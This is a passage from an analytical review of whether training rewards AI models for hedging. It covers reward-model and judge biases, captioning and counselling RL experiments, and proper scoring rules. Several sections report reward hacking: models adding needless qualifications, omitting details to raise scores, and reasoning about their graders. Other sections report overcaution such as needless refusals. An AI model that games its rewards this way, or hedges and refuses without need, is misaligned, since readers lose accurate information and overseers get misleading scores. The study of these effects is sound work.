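Hedges can also lower the marks for longer answers. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, wrote two versions of a good answer to each of 100 job interview questions. One version was plain, and the other gave the same information with hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven language models graded the answers on a five-point scale. The hedged versions scored 20% lower on average than the plain ones (2.61 against 3.28).

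The models' written reasons help explain the difference. Llama 70B, which was the harshest on hedges, praised the clarity of the plain answers in 8 of 11 simulated interviews but never that of the hedged ones. It credited the candidate with at least a basic grasp of the technical material in 7 of the plain interviews and 2 of the hedged ones. Together, the models criticised a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 plain ones, although both had the same amount of detail. They seem to have treated cautious wording as a sign of weaker knowledge.

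All the answers were competent, so the experiment measures only how much hedging lowers a good answer's score. It can't show whether hedging would make graders more lenient towards a bad one. The graders were also smaller than the leading models of the time, and the questions came mostly from software hiring, where confidence may help human candidates too. Kharchenko and colleagues add that women hedge slightly more than men in interviews, so a grader that penalises hedging could disadvantage them.

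### Vague answers that score well

The main evidence on the other side concerns vagueness. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether graders favour vague answers more than people do. Simply comparing the scores of vague and specific answers wouldn't settle this, because the two might also differ in length, tone or accuracy. The researchers instead made pairs of answers that differed mainly in vagueness:

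1. GPT-4o answered a question, usually about research on language technology.
2. It rewrote the answer to be more general, touching on many aspects of the topic without giving detail about any of them.
3. It rewrote the vague version to be specific again, at roughly the same length.

The researchers compared the answers from the second and third steps. Both sets had been rewritten, so any quirks that rewriting adds should appear in both.

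They summarized the results with two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the vague answer higher. Miscalibration, which here does not refer to stated confidence, is the share of pairs in which the grader disagrees with the majority of three people. A grader can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If people prefer the vague answer in 3 of 10 pairs and the grader prefers it in 3 other pairs, their skews are equal, but they disagree on 6 of the 10 pairs.

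The four reward models in the study scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of pairs, so they predicted the majority's choice no better than chance. Three language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

The human ratings in this comparison are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers recruited paid raters for the other features they tested, but they rated the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was about and could probably recognize the vague version. Their preference for specific answers to research questions is reasonable, but other readers might prefer a broad overview.

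To reduce the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues created 1,000 more training comparisons. They took pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vaguer, and kept the original chosen answer as the better one. After training on these pairs, the reward models favoured the vague answer 30 percentage points less often and disagreed with people 23 points less often, though the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 9 to 36 points. Their scores on a general test of reward models stayed almost the same.

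This remedy adds pairs in which the vague answer always loses. None of them compares a vague but honest answer with a specific false one, so a reward model trained on them could learn to penalize "sometime in autumn" even when the writer knows only the season. That would encourage the invented dates that Kalai and colleagues describe.

### Training a reward model on politer answers

Reward models can also become more favourable to hedged text by accident. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied whether reward models that learn to favour harmful medical or financial advice also favour harmful advice on other subjects. As a harmless comparison, they trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair counted as better. The politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedge words.

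The researchers then tested whether this reward model gave higher scores to the more hedged answer in 799 new pairs, each with one sound and one harmful answer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. Before training, the correlation between the gap in scores and the gap in hedge words was 0.07, so the scores had almost no relation to hedges or to anything that goes with them. After training, the correlation was 0.26.

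This is weak evidence that training on the politer answers taught the reward model to value hedges, because those answers differed in other ways that could have influenced it. They were 29% longer, so they had only slightly more hedges per 100 tokens (about 4.4, compared with 4.1). They were also warmer and less specific, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the other answers did.

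The correlation might even have risen without any new preference for hedges. Before training, the reward model scored sound advice about 37 points above harmful advice on average, but afterwards only 3 points above. The large gap could have masked a small existing effect of hedging, which then showed up in the correlation once the gap shrank. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train on pairs that differ only in their hedges.

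### Why the results differ

Vague answers sound more confident than hedged ones. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the specific answer explains that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". It contains no hedge and sounds just as confident as the specific answer, but it claims much less. A reward model could easily mark down "I'm not sure" and still give this sentence a good score. Training on such scores would teach an assistant to avoid mistakes by claiming less, without admitting any doubt.

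The explanation fits the results, but none of these studies scored plain, hedged and vague versions of the same answers. It is also unclear why reward models favour vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, in line with the reward-hack argument, that raters penalize vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove false, but they didn't test this. The rewriting instructions also called for an answer that "sounds comprehensive", so the reward models may have been rewarding breadth rather than vagueness.

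The grader's task probably matters too. A reward model trained on general preferences scores the answer as a whole, and an admission of doubt can lower that score. Hedged claims are harder for a judge that checks one claim at a time, because "the sign appears to be red" isn't plainly false if the sign is orange. *ClaimDiff-RL*, the image-captioning method that penalizes excess hedging, uses a judge that compares captions claim by claim. Each hedge beyond the number allowed without penalty cuts the reward by about 10%, and five excess hedges cut it by 39%.

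The penalty shows that the developers saw hedging as a way to game this kind of judge. They didn't tune the size of the penalty, so it doesn't indicate how much a hedge would have gained without it. An experiment that gave the same hedged and plain answers to both a claim-checking judge and a general reward model would be more informative.

Different instructions might also explain why human graders reacted differently. In the 2024 study of judges, people who had to decide whether an answer was right ignored the hedges. In the data behind the early reward model, raters who had to pick the better of two texts chose hedged texts slightly less often. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that confident answers look more helpful to raters. The rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* gives points for "I think", so a judge that follows it should favour hedged answers. But these studies used different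 texts as well as different instructions, so they can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

The result may also depend on the field. Kharchenko and colleagues note that scientists value hedges for leaving room for discussion, whereas interviewers tend to hear them as uncertainty. Graders trained on scientific writing might therefore rate hedged text more favourably than the models in the hiring test did, and AI reviewers of research papers would be a good place to test this.

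Experiments best support the explanation that graders learn how to treat confidence and vagueness from the comparisons they are trained on. Leng and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues both changed those comparisons, and the reward models' scores changed as intended. The preference for politer answers also changed how scores varied with hedging, though the reason is uncertain. The penalty for hedges can therefore change with the comparisons, and a developer whose raters like cautious answers could end up with a reward model that favours them.

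Length could also hide a penalty for hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that models sometimes write longer answers when they are unsure, because they hedge, qualify and elaborate more. A reward model that favours length may score the cautious answer higher even though it penalises the hedges. This was more likely with older reward models, and the same paper reports that extra length earns little more beyond roughly 100 tokens. Correcting for length alone might not solve the problem, since Fein and colleagues warn that removing one bias can lead models to exploit another.

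The differences may also come from the wording of the hedges. Fein and colleagues tested a conspicuous admission of doubt at the start of a short answer. One of their reward models, the leader of RewardBench 2, was also the starting point for the politeness experiment. Before the extra training, its scores for that experiment's long advice answers were almost unrelated to the number of hedge words. Mild hedges such as "usually" or "in many cases" may not have affected the scores, or the difference between sound and harmful advice may have masked their effect. These phrases are much closer to the routine caveats of AI assistants than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", so the penalty for open admissions of doubt may not apply to them.

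## Cases in which trained models hedge more

A grader that favors hedges changes how a model writes only if the model trains on that grader's scores. The best evidence of a reward hack would show that a model hedged more after training and that the extra hedges raised its score without helping readers. Studies of image captions, revised research papers and counselling replies come close, but none settles all three points.

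### Hedged and shortened image captions

A detailed caption makes dozens of small claims about objects, colours, numbers and text. A model that can't tell whether an awning is red or orange can avoid a mistake by writing "red or orange". *ClaimDiff-RL* trains a captioning model to avoid such hedges. The model is Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight vision-language model, after fine-tuning on captions from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It writes eight captions for each of 10,000 images, and training makes the captions with above-average rewards more likely.

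The reward depends on how each caption compares with one that Gemini wrote for the same image. Gemini is also the judge:

1. The judge lists the points on which the two captions differ, such as the colour of the awning or the number of chairs.
2. It checks each point against the image and decides which caption is right. Gemini's own caption can lose.
3. It rates the severity of each error. A false claim normally counts as 1.6, a missing or incomplete detail as 1.25, and a fault of style as 1.
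4. A formula turns the totals into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = ½ − ½ × (model's errors − Gemini's errors) / (1.6 × number of differences)

Suppose the captions differ on five points. The model makes one false claim and omits one detail, for a total of 2.85, while Gemini makes one false claim, for a total of 1.6. The model's reward is then about 0.42, compared with 0.5 for a caption exactly as good as Gemini's.

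Under this reward, a hedge improves the model's score whenever the judge doesn't flag it. If the awning is orange, "red" adds 1.6 to the model's errors, while "red or orange" adds nothing unless the judge flags it. The judge's instructions are to flag a hedge whenever the image clearly supports a definite claim. The researchers added a second safeguard, the penalty on excess hedges mentioned in earlier sections. A program counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears", "roughly", "hard to tell" and "A or B", and the penalty applies once a caption contains more than one for every full 90 words.

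Training with and without this penalty gave these results:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases per 100 words | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| False claims per caption | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Errors per caption beyond Gemini's | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The penalty roughly halved the hedging, from the equivalent of about four hedges per 250-word caption to about two. A caption of that length can contain up to two hedges without being penalized, so the model may have learned to hedge about as much as it could without losing reward.

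Many of the extra hedges were probably unnecessary. If they had mostly covered claims that the model would otherwise have got wrong, removing them should have produced more false claims, but the number fell slightly, by about 13 across the 160 test images. The model might have left out the doubtful details instead, but the number of missing facts rose by only about 6.

The last row of the table gives some evidence that hedging also raised the score. It compares the model's errors with Gemini's on a separate set of 3,000 images, using a measure similar to the training reward. The version that could hedge freely did better, as we would expect if hedging made the judge less likely to penalize doubtful claims.

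The penalty very likely caused the drop in hedging, since it was the only planned difference between the two versions. It is less clear that the reward taught the model to hedge, because the paper doesn't report how often the model hedged before reinforcement learning. The model could have learned to hedge from Gemini's captions during fine-tuning, in which case the reward without the penalty merely failed to remove the hedges.

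The same researchers also trained the model on a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole caption. They instructed the judge to penalize false claims more than omissions, and to penalize "strategic hedging" when the image was clear. The reward rose quickly, and the captions became much shorter, with fewer false claims but more omissions.

Training on the single score made the model's captions less informative. On a public captioning test, its score for stating how many objects an image contained fell from 44.1 out of 100 before reinforcement learning to 37.0, or to 31.1 when the judge had no Gemini caption for comparison. Training on the claim-by-claim reward raised the score from 44.1 to 49.8.

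This is a clearer reward hack than the hedging, because the model was also measured before training and the runs differed only in the reward. Training on that reward caused the model to omit details, which raised its scores but gave the reader less information. A count of hedges wouldn't detect this. A short caption avoids mistakes without expressing any doubt, as do the vague answers that some reward models score highly. Penalizing hedges can therefore move a model towards omission, and an evaluator who counts only hedges would record that as an improvement.

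### Research papers revised for review

Reward models and judges usually give lower scores to answers that open with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Scientific writing is a likely exception, since researchers expect some caution from each other. Liao and colleagues tested how models handle such writing, using 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. The papers all predate ChatGPT, so no chatbot had influenced their style.

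The researchers gave each paragraph to twelve models without the rest of the paper. They told the models that the paper would go to a leading conference and asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review. Another model then counted the ungrounded qualifications. To check its accuracy, the researchers planted sentences of known types. The counting model caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and grounded limitations.

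The table gives ungrounded qualifications per 100 words for some of the models. The last column gives the share of the authors' claims that were retracted in a revision for review. A claim counts as retracted if the revision described it as not shown or as holding only in a narrower form.

| Writer | Asked to polish | Asked to revise for review | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
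| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added the most ungrounded qualifications, especially to paragraphs that analysed results. It wrote 1.30 per 100 words in these paragraphs, compared with 0.04 in the originals, and almost every one contained at least one ungrounded qualification. Models from other developers added few, except that Grok 4.7 added a fair number to discussion paragraphs (0.54 per 100 words).

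Of the requests the researchers tried, asking a model to address a reviewer's likely concerns increased hedging the most. Even Claude Opus 5.5 then added at least one ungrounded qualification in about a third of its revisions, and GPT-6 Astra did so in about four fifths. None of the twelve models added qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph.

Asking a model to maximize the paper's chance of acceptance had a much weaker effect. This suggests that the models weren't just writing whatever they expected to earn a good review, since this request should then have worked at least as well as the others. A request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention review was nearly as effective as a request to survive review. GPT-6 Astra wrote 0.61 qualifications per 100 words when asked for accuracy and 0.77 when asked to survive review, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote about as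 many under either request. The effective requests seem to share an instruction to check the claims.

In another test, the models wrote paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, with no draft to criticize and no mention of review. GPT-6 Astra still wrote 0.98 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words of discussion, while no other model exceeded 0.22. The papers' original discussion paragraphs scored 0.38, partly because the authors knew of limits that weren't on the list.

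### Whether the qualifications help

AI reviewers gave higher scores to paragraphs with ungrounded qualifications. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score 144 revised paragraphs from 1 to 10, with those qualifications and after another model had deleted only the qualifying part of each sentence. On average, the deletions lowered the overall score by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12 points. Scores fell with both reviewers and for all four models whose revisions they read.

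The reviewers sometimes complained that a paragraph was too cautious but still scored it well. GPT models' revisions that drew this complaint averaged at least 6.5 points, compared with less than 6 for the same models' polished versions.

Part of the effect may come from length. The deletions removed about a fifth of the words, and the score fell by 0.41 points in the third of paragraphs that lost the fewest words and by 1.24 in the third that lost the most. The instructions also matter, because the reviewers had to judge whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph and saw nothing else from the paper. A narrower claim almost always does better on that criterion, even if evidence elsewhere in the paper supports the broader one.

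This result differs from the penalty for "I'm not sure" in the earlier tests, possibly because the hedges are worded differently. "These gains do not by themselves establish a general advantage" expresses doubt about the evidence and makes the writer sound careful, while "I'm not entirely sure" expresses doubt about the writer's own knowledge. A grader that favors an authoritative tone could easily reward the first and penalize the second.

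The two PhD students mentioned earlier checked 60 qualifications from revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. GPT-6 Astra wrote 36 of the 60. The students judged 16 qualifications warranted and 36 redundant, often because the original had already stated the limit.

The retractions were better founded. The students agreed that GPT-6 Astra had retracted 18 of the claims they checked, and both considered 13 of them warranted and only one unnecessary. None of the 18 retractions concerned a claim that both students thought the paper supported. In one case, the authors had attributed a result to the length of the input texts, but they never separated length from other features of the data. The model withdrew this explanation after seeing only one paragraph, and the full paper confirmed that the retraction was warranted.

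The model also weakened some claims that were sound. One paper said that the plain-language summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more than others, and its readability scores confirmed this. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". Someone reading that would doubt a claim that had good evidence.

Four other PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's polished paragraphs with the versions it had revised for a reviewer, without knowing which was which. They rated the revisions harder to read (5.05 out of 7 for ease, against 5.75) and the authors less certain (3.38 out of 5, against 4.35). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. The sample is tiny, and the two versions differed in more than their qualifications, so the ratings are only weak evidence that the qualifications caused the lower scores.

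### What could have taught GPT models to write this way

Training on scores like those of the AI reviewers could produce this style, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6 Astra had any such training. Liao and colleagues studied only finished models, and their two reviewers came from other companies. All the GPT models from GPT-5.1 onwards ran with high reasoning effort, so turning reasoning on can't alone explain the rise from 0.07 to 0.94 qualifications per 100 words. Something else changed between versions, possibly the reward, the training examples or the models' ability to predict what reviewers object to.

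The study also has no human comparison for its main task. The original paragraphs show how researchers write, but nobody asked researchers to revise a paragraph for a hostile reader. People who have to answer a reviewer without running new experiments probably add caveats too. A model could learn to do this from the many published papers revised this way, even if its training never rewarded hedging.

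Models differed substantially in a test of repeated revision, even though all of them had a reason to add caveats. Each model wrote a critical review of a paragraph from a paper, then revised the paragraph to address the review without new results. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 11% of the original claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18% and GPT-6 Astra 25%. Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted only 1.2%, although it also added qualifications. In one case, a GPT model changed a claim that a network "has better stability properties" into a statement that the authors made no such claim.

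These percentages are less certain than the comparison between models. They depend on the model that tracked each claim, and the PhD students counted far fewer retractions than that model did in the revisions they checked. GPT-6 Astra also retracted the most claims when two other models did the tracking, but their results often differed on which claims were retracted.

If a developer trained on AI reviews, the qualifications could meet all the conditions for a reward hack. Liao and colleagues warn against using scores from AI reviews to choose or train revisions without checking the qualifications against the evidence. They have good evidence that some graders reward the qualifications and moderate evidence that most of the qualifications don't help readers, but no direct evidence that a reward caused them.

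### Hedges that appear during preference training

Researchers can see a reward produce new behaviour only by watching a model during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) follows a model that acts as a counsellor and is scored by a reward model that learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. When trained on that score alone, the counsellor rose to a peak of 3.69 on MindEval, a test that scores simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6. It then fell to 3.37 while the reward model's score kept rising.

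The researchers developed a method called Dynalize to find out what the counsellor was exploiting and to discourage it. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 replies, each marked as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and describes them. A smaller model then checks every new reply for the habits on the list, and training uses this reward:

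reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply

A habit leaves the list once it stops appearing. With these penalties, the counsellor reached 3.92 on MindEval and finished at 3.80. Two other judges scoring the same sessions also found that it finished ahead of the version without penalties.

Of the 20 habits that Dynalize found in counselling, two are clearly hedges: a disclaimer before an observation, such as "tell me if this misses the mark", and a heavily qualified question, such as "I want to understand that part a bit, if you're up for it". A third habit, offering the client a choice between two paths, is closer to listing several answers. When the researchers trained the counsellor on whole conversations with a simulated client, Dynalize again found heavy hedging on simple questions. In creative writing, none of the 15 habits was a hedge. Instead, the model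 inflated its plots, and by the end of training almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic".

In the counselling run without penalties, the share of replies that began with the empty phrase "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the run, more than 90% of replies contained at least one of the 20 habits, and the average number per reply had almost tripled. Training on a preference score clearly increased a whole set of habits in this run, unlike in the studies of captions and papers.

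The evidence about hedges in particular is weaker. A habit that appears in high-scoring replies may just accompany something else that raises the score, and the researchers didn't add or remove hedges to see how the score changed. The language model that compiled the list was also told to look for bad habits, which could lead it to count harmless ones.

Some of these hedges may be good counselling. "Tell me if this misses the mark" invites the client to correct a wrong interpretation. A counsellor who drops the hedge comes closer to the first habit that Dynalize penalized, which was telling clients what their experience meant before they had agreed. Dynalize began penalizing confident interpretations at step 5 and hedged ones at step 87, so the earlier penalty might have encouraged the hedging.

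Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons in which the better reply showed none of the listed habits and the worse one showed at least one. Training on the repaired reward model still led to reward hacking, but with mostly different habits. None of the 15 new habits was named as a hedge, though one involved long chains of "maybe" and "perhaps". This is further evidence that the comparisons determine which empty phrases are rewarded, and that when one is removed, others can replace it.

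In a more general account of reward hacking, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain that answers often improve early in training and then get worse as the model exploits weaknesses in the reward model. They name excessive repetition and overcautious answers as typical results. But an "overcautious" answer can be a needless refusal as well as a needless hedge, and the experiment by Yao and colleagues showed how easily a badly designed reward can produce refusals. A count of overcautious answers could therefore support the argument about hedging only if it separated the two.

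### What developers report about excessive caution

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing how it tested the model, Anthropic reports large improvements over Claude Sonnet 4.6 in factual accuracy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It names "wet blanket" responses as an exception. The term suggests replies that are too discouraging, which may or may not contain hedges, so this is at most a hint that training against one fault can worsen another.

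Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says needless refusals are substantially less common than in the previous model, but mentions a tendency to make refusals too elaborate. Its honesty tests include one for overconfidence and none named for excessive hedging. Developers who measure only overconfidence could easily miss a model that hedges everything, because it would do well on the test.

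The same document reports that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, with apparently modest effects on its behaviour. A model that expects a grader might add caveats to protect its answer. The argument here does not depend on such deliberate hedging, because training can reinforce a phrase that happens to score well even if the model never considers the grader.

### Imitation, sycophancy and policy as causes

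The simplest rival explanation is that models imitate cautious writing. This could well account for hedges in captions, since the model in *ClaimDiff-RL* learned from another model's captions before it received any reward. It explains GPT-6 Astra's qualifications less well, because they were over 20 times as common as in the papers it revised. Imitation would explain them only if the model had learned specifically how people write when they expect criticism.

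Training against sycophancy could also produce caveats. If raters or judges penalize a model for agreeing too readily, it can lower the risk of a penalty by disputing a small part of whatever the user says. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, describes this pattern in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Horn's example, Claude Opus 5.5 calls a literal claim wrong but "a weaker version of it" plausible, wording that seems to have little to do with whether the claim is true. Horn suggests several possible causes, including attempts to avoid sycophancy or sound sophisticated, and rewards for adding caveats.

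Horn's post is one user's impression, without counts, and the model it describes added almost no ungrounded qualifications when Liao and colleagues asked it to revise papers for review. Both observations could be accurate, because a user who states an opinion gives the model something to disagree with, while a request to revise a paragraph may not. To test this, an evaluator could present the same claim as the user's opinion, as a stranger's opinion and as the model's own earlier answer. If training against sycophancy is the cause, the model should add the most caveats to the claim presented as the user's opinion.

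Sycophancy training could explain GPT-6 Astra's retractions, since the model was disputing the authors' claims. It can't easily explain why the model also added many qualifications when it wrote from a list of results, where the only conclusions it could doubt were its own.

Developers may also ask for caution deliberately, and caveats they reward on purpose aren't a reward hack. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec included "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. One of the three general goals in the 2025 version is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A company with that goal has a reason to reward caveats even when they don't help the user.

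This explanation works better for a line about seeing a doctor than for an extra caveat in a research paper, because such a caveat protects OpenAI from very little. The 2025 document also treats needless hedging as a fault. OpenAI's reorganized version of the document can't explain the results either, because Liao and colleagues had collected all their revisions by October 8, 2026, and OpenAI announced it later that month.

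Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a description of the values and conduct it wants from the model. The January 2026 version lists needless warnings and caveats among the faults Claude should avoid. Both companies' written policies discourage empty hedging, so any that remains is more likely to be unintended. But training scores can differ from written policy, because raters who have read "avoid needless caveats" may still prefer the answer with the caveat, especially if they can't tell whether it is needed.

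### The decline of medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of language models' medical answers with a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. If training generally rewarded empty caveats, these disclaimers should have become more common as developers trained their models more heavily, because they are easy to add, they suit almost any health question, and few raters would object to them.

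The decline in medical disclaimers is good evidence against the broadest version of the argument, in which any hedge that is hard to fault will spread. A disclaimer on every medical answer is uninformative by this report's definition, and training did not preserve it. Users may have found the disclaimers annoying and preferred answers without them, or developers may have removed them as the models' medical knowledge improved. In either case, the pressure against the disclaimers was stronger than any reward for them.

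Models may still hedge in other ways despite the decline. A model can drop "I am not a doctor" and still write "this may be related to several conditions". Some warnings have also remained common, such as the safety caveats Sadi and colleagues counted in 2026, though caveats are expected in answers about hazards.

The newest models could also have started to hedge more. GPT-4o and the other early GPT models that Liao and colleagues tested added hardly any ungrounded qualifications, and the clear increase began with GPT-5.5, which is too recent for a 2025 study to cover. Developers can easily spot and remove disclaimers because they use nearly the same words every time. Qualifications such as "These results do not by themselves establish" vary from paragraph to paragraph and look like careful reasoning, so they could spread for much longer before anyone decided to train against them.

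## Proper scoring rules for hedging words

A grader that rewards or penalizes hedges in general gives a model little reason to put them in the right places. A proper scoring rule gives the model a reason, because it treats each hedge as a stated probability and compares that probability with the outcome. A rule is proper if speakers get their best expected score by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement gets a worse one.

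The best-known example is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a speaker believes that the claim has a probability q of being true. The expected score for stating p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the speaker can't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so stating the true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

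A small change to the formula removes this property. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, discuss a score that looks as reasonable, the absolute difference between p and x. Under this score, anyone more than 50% sure does best to state 100%. For example, a speaker who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.42 by saying so but only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

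### What weather forecasters meant by hedging

Meteorologists worked on this problem long before AI assistants existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would base their forecasts on the scoring system, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He noted that it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. His score was meant to remove any reason to hedge in this way. Some colleagues at the US Weather Bureau objected to it, partly, he wrote, because they were disillusioned to find how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

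In 1967, Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein defined hedging as stating a probability that differs from one's belief. Jolliffe, in *Playing the score*, quotes their statements that meteorologists should not hedge and that a meteorologist scored by a particular system can and should be expected to hedge to get the best score. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true under a proper score, because the honest forecast then also scores best.

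Hedging in the forecasters' sense can therefore be the opposite of hedging in the everyday sense. Under the plain-distance score, a forecaster who believes 70% hedges by reporting 100%. An assistant hedges in the same way when it states a guess as fact because a test gives no credit for doubt, but not when it says "probably" and is 70% sure. Both senses apply when an assistant is sure of something but says "might" because the score rewards caution.

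Proper scores began as rewards for people. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s saw them as a way to get experts to express their judgements as probabilities. Training a language model with a proper score applies the same idea, provided that someone can convert the model's hedging words into probabilities.

### Scoring 100 answers

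Suppose that an assistant gives 100 answers and 70 are right. Suppose also that readers take "certainly" to mean 100%, "almost certainly" 90%, "probably" 70% and "might" 50%. The assistant could word its answers in these ways:

| Wording | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" on all 100 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "Might" on all 100 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Probably" on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
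| "Almost certainly" on 50 (45 right), "might" on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The middle columns come from splitting the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Base uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every wording. Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability a phrase conveys and how often answers with that phrase are right, averaged over the answers. For "certainly" it is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Resolution measures how well the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, one group is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, so each is 20 points from the overall 70%, and the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04.

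The last two wordings both have zero calibration error, so an evaluator who measured only calibration would rate them equally. But the last one puts 25 of the 30 errors in one half, which affects only the resolution and, through it, the full score.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) make the same point with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can even guarantee good calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather.

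Calibration errors are also easier to repair. If a third forecaster says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one, the Brier score is 0.0625, all of it calibration error. Anyone who keeps a record will notice that 75% always means rain and can correct for it. Foster and Hart prove that a simple version of this correction works even if nobody knows the pattern in advance. It replaces each forecast with the share of rainy days that followed that forecast in the past. No such replacement helps with the forecaster who always says 50%, because those forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

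The Brier score also determines the penalty for hedging. If readers take a plain answer to mean 100% and "probably" to mean 70%, the penalties are 0 for a plain right answer, 0.09 for a hedged right answer, 0.49 for a hedged wrong one and 1 for a plain wrong one. This order matches OpenAI's 2025 ranking, but the Brier score also gives the size of the gaps. In the notation of the break-even formula, c is 0.09 and s is 0.51, so the assistant should hedge when it is less than 85% sure. With the Brier score, this threshold is always halfway between the two readings, because the best phrase is the one whose meaning is closest to the assistant's belief.

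### When a uniform hedge scores best

If an assistant is right 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it scores best by saying "probably" on every answer. Using any other single wording, or varying the wording at random, adds calibration error. Brier considered this a merit of his score because it encourages forecasters with no skill to state the usual frequency of rain instead of always predicting the more likely outcome. The rule rewards an assistant for using what it knows about its own errors, but doesn't give it that knowledge.

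Even an assistant with some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones can earn most of the available improvement with a uniform hedge. In the example, moving from "certainly" to "probably" on all answers improves the score by 0.09, and sorting the answers improves it by only another 0.04. Training could plausibly achieve the first improvement and make slow progress on the second. The incentive shrinks for a more accurate assistant. If 95 of the 100 answers are right, "certainly" on everything scores 0.05 and a uniform 95% scores 0.0475, while "might" on everything still scores 0.25, so a proper score strongly discourages blanket doubt from a model that is usually right.

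A different rule could give every uniform wording the same score, so that none of them was rewarded. Forecasters call such a score equitable. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that an equitable score can't also be strictly proper, at least if it averages separate scores for each forecast. To see why, suppose that all constant forecasts score the same when it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 30% then expects the same score whatever they say, and has no reason to say 30%.

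An evaluator can still make a uniform hedge visible by reporting the improvement over one:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / base uncertainty)

By this measure, "probably" for every answer scores 0, the mixed wording scores 0.19 and "certainly" scores −0.43. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that the measure is not proper if the evaluator estimates the base uncertainty from the same answers, although the problem disappears in large samples.

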